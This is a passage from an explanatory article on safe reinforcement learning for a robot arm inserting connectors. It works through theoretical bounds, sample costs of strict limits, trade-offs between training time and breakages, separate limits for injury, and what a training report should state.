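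Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.02. The last term is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01/0.01 = 0.18. Cutting δ to 0.005 halves the term to 0.09. If χ is 0.03 and the other two terms are zero, the bound on the failure probability falls from 0.21 to 0.12.

Reducing the distance δ slows learning. Because δ grows roughly with the square of the change in the network's weights, cutting it to a quarter halves the step, and the policy needs about twice as many updates to change by the same amount. If the run goes from 100 updates of 20 trials each to 200, the bound on expected failures over the whole run rises from 420 to 480, even though the bound for each trial falls. In practice, ε also tends to shrink when the policy changes less, so small steps are more worthwhile than they appear from this calculation.

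Overestimating danger can offset the last term too. With Δ = 0.018, the third term is exactly 0.18. But a critic that overestimates danger also rejects more harmless pushes.

With γ = 0.99, the last term can be far above 1, so the bound is as uninformative for long tasks as the one for constrained policy optimization. The proof also cannot fully account for the critic's early errors, which caused failures even when the limit was zero.

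A second theorem concerns speed. The policy's shortfall in reward after T updates is at most a sum of terms that shrink with T, and one of them is proportional to

K · (sum of the penalty weights so far)/T, where K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)²

A stricter limit barely raises K. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.005, the maximum K is 36.9 for a limit of 0.1 and 37 for a limit of zero. If a strict limit noticeably slows learning, that is more likely because it keeps the penalty weights high for longer. In the team's simulations, stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower gains in reward.

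The paper also shows that if the limit shrinks over time in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of practice. Quadrupling the practice then doubles the bound on failures.

### The number of samples a strict limit requires

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy under a cost limit. With a relaxed limit, the final policy may exceed the limit by a small tolerance τ. With a strict limit, it may not exceed it at all. In both cases its reward must be within τ of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

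relaxed: S · A/((1 − γ)³ · τ²)

strict: S · A/((1 − γ)⁵ · τ² · ζ²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The Slater constant ζ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy.

The relaxed formula is the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning with no limit, so with a small tolerance, the constraint requires almost no extra samples. The strict formula is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where ζ is how far the safest policy falls below the limit. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, ζ can be at most 10. If ζ is 5, a strict limit takes 4 times as many samples as a relaxed one. If ζ is 1, it takes 100 times as many. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

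The gap between the limit and the safest policy's cost matters because the algorithm only has estimates of the cost. To guarantee that it meets the real limit, it has to aim for a tighter one. If the limit is 0.5 and the safest policy has a cost of 0.4, tightening the limit by more than 0.1 would leave no policy to choose from, so the estimates have to be accurate to within 0.1.

These formulas show how the difficulty grows, but they overestimate training time. For a toy version of the connector task with 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the relaxed formula gives 40 million samples, or about 1,100 hours at ten actions a second. Real systems learn faster because neural networks generalize across similar states, which the formulas don't account for.

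The bounds also cover only the final policy, not harm during learning. They assume a simulator that can try any action from any state, so collecting samples breaks nothing. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) finds a similar gap for learning from actual trials. With H steps per trial, a strict limit multiplies the number of trials by H²/ζ². The paper's guarantee of zero violations still covers only the final policy, and its measure of violations during training lets trials below the limit offset trials above it.

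### Learning with no violations

An algorithm that starts with no information cannot rule out violations, so *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) offers a weaker guarantee that the share of trials exceeding the limit by any given amount shrinks towards zero.

A stronger guarantee requires a policy already known to be safe by some margin. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that, with such a policy, an algorithm can very probably avoid all violations during learning. Its total shortfall in reward over K trials grows with √K. If a safe policy exists but isn't known in advance, violations can occur, but their total stays below a fixed bound.

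The arm can explore only as much as the unused part of its safety budget allows. Suppose the budget is 0.5 violating steps per trial, the known policy is expected to use 0.3, and an untested push could add at most 2. The arm can try the push in 10% of trials, because 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. If the known policy uses 0.4, the arm can try the push in only 5% of trials and takes twice as long to learn what it does. As results come in, the worst-case estimate falls and the arm can push more often.

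*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind most results of this kind, and this example uses both. The first is that the violation at any step has an upper bound, and the second is that the algorithm knows how much of the budget the safe policy leaves unused.

Yu and colleagues proved a bound on the shortfall of their algorithm, DOPE+, that is also proportional to √K divided by the spare budget, where K is the number of trials. Halving the spare budget doubles the bound, and halving the average shortfall per trial takes four times as many trials. In *DOPE* (2021), which DOPE+ improves on, the uncertainty can be so large at first that no new policy passes the safety check, so the algorithm runs only the known safe policy for a set number of trials. Wendl and colleagues' regret bound for SOOPER likewise depends on a backup policy that is safe from the start.

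*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) suggests that safety need not slow learning much. It studies robots that first explore without a reward and then plan for whatever task they receive. The algorithm starts with a known safe policy plus occasional random actions. Once its model predicts that policy well enough, the algorithm repeatedly picks the policy with the most uncertain predictions among those it can show to be safe. With high probability it causes no safety violations while exploring, and it needs as many trials as the best unconstrained methods, up to a constant factor. That factor still matters on a real robot arm, where a factor of 30 would turn a day of trials into a month.

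"Zero violation" in most of these proofs means that every policy's expected cost stays within the budget. In the example above, the arm could try the untested push in one trial out of ten and bend a pin each time, and this would still count as zero violation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) instead guarantees safety at every step, with high probability, and limits the length of the exploration phase. That limit grows with the number of states and the number of visits each one needs, so it could be very large for an arm guided by cameras.

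*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an intermediate position by allowing bounded violations during an initial estimation phase and, with high probability, none afterwards. If that phase lasted 200 trials and each trial's policy exceeded the cost budget by at most 0.5, the total excess would be at most 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage to the robot one unit of cost represents.

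### When caution slows learning and when it speeds it up

Caution slows learning when it rules out actions that the task needs. Ray and colleagues object to the rule that a robot should only enter states it can return from, because the rule excludes good irreversible actions along with bad ones. An arm that followed it could never seat a connector that locks permanently. A tight limit can also lower final performance, as the fixed range of joint angles did in *A Walk in the Park*. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes an algorithm that explores faster than SafeOpt but ends with a smaller set of safe settings.

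Caution speeds learning when safety violations are slow to fix. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a milk carton while taking it out of a fridge. The robot learns nothing more until someone has wiped up the milk and replaced the carton.

Suppose a connector trial takes 30 seconds including the reset, and each violation stops practice for 15 minutes. With violations in 10% of trials, the average time per trial is 30 + 0.1 × 900 = 120 seconds, so 1,000 trials take 33.3 hours. If a more conservative strategy reduces violations to 1% of trials, the average falls to 39 seconds. Even if that strategy needs 3,000 trials, the arm finishes slightly sooner, after 32.5 hours.

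Simulated comparisons usually leave out the time people spend resetting a robot after it falls, because a simulator resets instantly and the learning curves count only steps. If each fall in *SafeExplorer*'s Go1 experiment had taken two minutes of a person's time, standard PPO would have needed about 580 hours of help and SafeExplorer about 28.

Safety measures can also prevent trials that would have taught the robot nothing useful. The robot in *A Walk in the Park* made no progress in simulation until its range of movement was restricted. The CBF-RL policy trained with a filter and a penalty outperformed one trained with neither, even when it ran without the filter. Recovery RL usually completed its tasks about as often as other methods, with fewer violations. Caution is therefore most likely to save at least as much time as it takes when the forbidden actions contribute little to the task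 and each mistake takes a long time to repair.

### Comparing a strict and a loose setting

Once the engineer has estimates of training time and breakages, the choice for equipment is a cost calculation. Suppose a strict setting takes 40 hours and causes 0.5 breakages on average, while a loose one takes 10 hours and causes 4. Both produce equally good policies, and an hour of robot and staff time costs 50. If a repair costs R, the totals are

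strict: 40 × 50 + 0.5R = 2,000 + 0.5R

loose: 10 × 50 + 4R = 500 + 4R

The two settings cost the same when 3.5R = 1,500, so the strict setting is cheaper once a repair costs more than about 430. R should include lost time as well as parts. The loose setting is cheaper if the typical repair is a bent connector that costs 5 and takes ten minutes to replace. The strict setting is slightly cheaper if it is a gripper that needs 250 worth of parts and four hours of downtime, for a total of 450.

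The choice of setting depends heavily on the estimated number of breakages, which is usually the least certain figure. If the loose setting causes 2 breakages instead of 4, the break-even repair cost rises from about 430 to 1,000. A short pilot run with scrap parts can narrow the estimate before the engineer chooses a setting.

Average cost is also a poor guide when spare parts are limited. If breakages happen independently and the laboratory has three spare grippers, the loose setting has about a 57% chance of breaking more than three and halting the project, compared with about 0.2% for the strict setting. A laboratory that would wait two months for a new gripper might choose the strict setting even if each repair were cheap.

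### Why injury needs a separate limit

Applying the same calculation to injuries would mean putting a price on them. The loose setting saves time worth 1,500. If it also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of crushing a technician's finger, then, ignoring breakages, it is the better choice under this formula whenever the engineer values the finger at less than 1.5 million.

A laboratory can weigh broken connectors against saved hours because it pays for the connectors, benefits from the hours, and can buy replacements. An injured technician does not benefit from the saved hours, may never have agreed to the risk, and may not recover. Regulators do weigh small risks to people against costs, but they do so publicly and for everyone, which does not entitle one laboratory to decide for itself what risk to people is acceptable.

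The engineer would also need to know the probability of injury for each setting, and ordinary practice runs are far too short to measure it. Ray and colleagues argue that robots should never injure people while exploring and that safety requirements should be separate from task performance. In practice, the engineer first rejects any setting that fails the limits protecting people, then compares costs only among the rest.

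### How little a clean record proves

If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/n. The table assumes 30 seconds per trial.

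| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 250 hours |

Engineers would need to run a safety function for about 6.8 million hours without a failure, or more than 770 years on one machine, to show by testing alone that it meets the ISO 10218-1 figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. They therefore rely on the design of the safety controller and the known reliability of its parts.

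The trials also have to be independent and resemble later use. If failures depend on the connector batch, and all 300 trials used connectors from only ten batches, the trials are closer to ten independent observations than to 300. As many as 26% of batches could still cause failures.

The policy also changes during training. Suppose the algorithm updates the policy every 20 trials and the arm completes 300 trials without a violation. Those trials cover 15 different policies, and the last one ran for only 20 of them. A policy that commits a violation in 10% of trials still has a 12% chance of completing 20 without one. To estimate the final policy's violation rate, the engineer has to freeze it and start a new count.

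Choosing the policy with the fewest failures out of several weakens the evidence further. If five policies all fail in 1% of trials and the engineer tests each one 100 times, there is about a 90% chance that at least one has no failures, so the chosen policy needs a new set of trials.

### What a training report should state

To judge a method's safety, a reader needs to know how many violations occurred, how much the robot practiced and what help it received. The table gives an example for the connector arm, using invented figures.

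| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of a violation | Peak force above 20 newtons, measured 1,000 times a second |
| Limit and period | At most 5 violations during practice |
| Amount of practice | 1,500 trials, 1,100 successes, 12.5 hours including resets |
| Violations at each stage | 3 while recording data, 2 while training the backup policy, 4 in practice |
| Severity | Highest force 31 newtons, 2 connectors broken |
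| Help and repairs | 62 takeovers by a person, 140 by the backup policy, 1.5 hours of repairs |
| Abandoned runs | 2 runs with other settings, 7 violations |
| Final test | Frozen policy with the backup on, 300 new connectors, no violations: failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence |

The count for each stage matters because a method can move its failures to an earlier stage. SafeExplorer, for example, had falls while its backup policies were being trained. Abandoned runs also belong in the total, because if an engineer tries three settings on the arm, all three can damage it. A plot of violations over time would show whether they stopped or only became less frequent.

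The report should also state whether the final test used the filter or backup policy. Ideally, it should include results with and without it, using a simulator or scrap parts if testing without it is too risky. If the method has a guarantee, the report should state what the guarantee limits (expected cost, the chance of any violation in a trial, or violations at every step), whether it applies during training or only to the final policy, and which of its assumptions the team checked on the robot.
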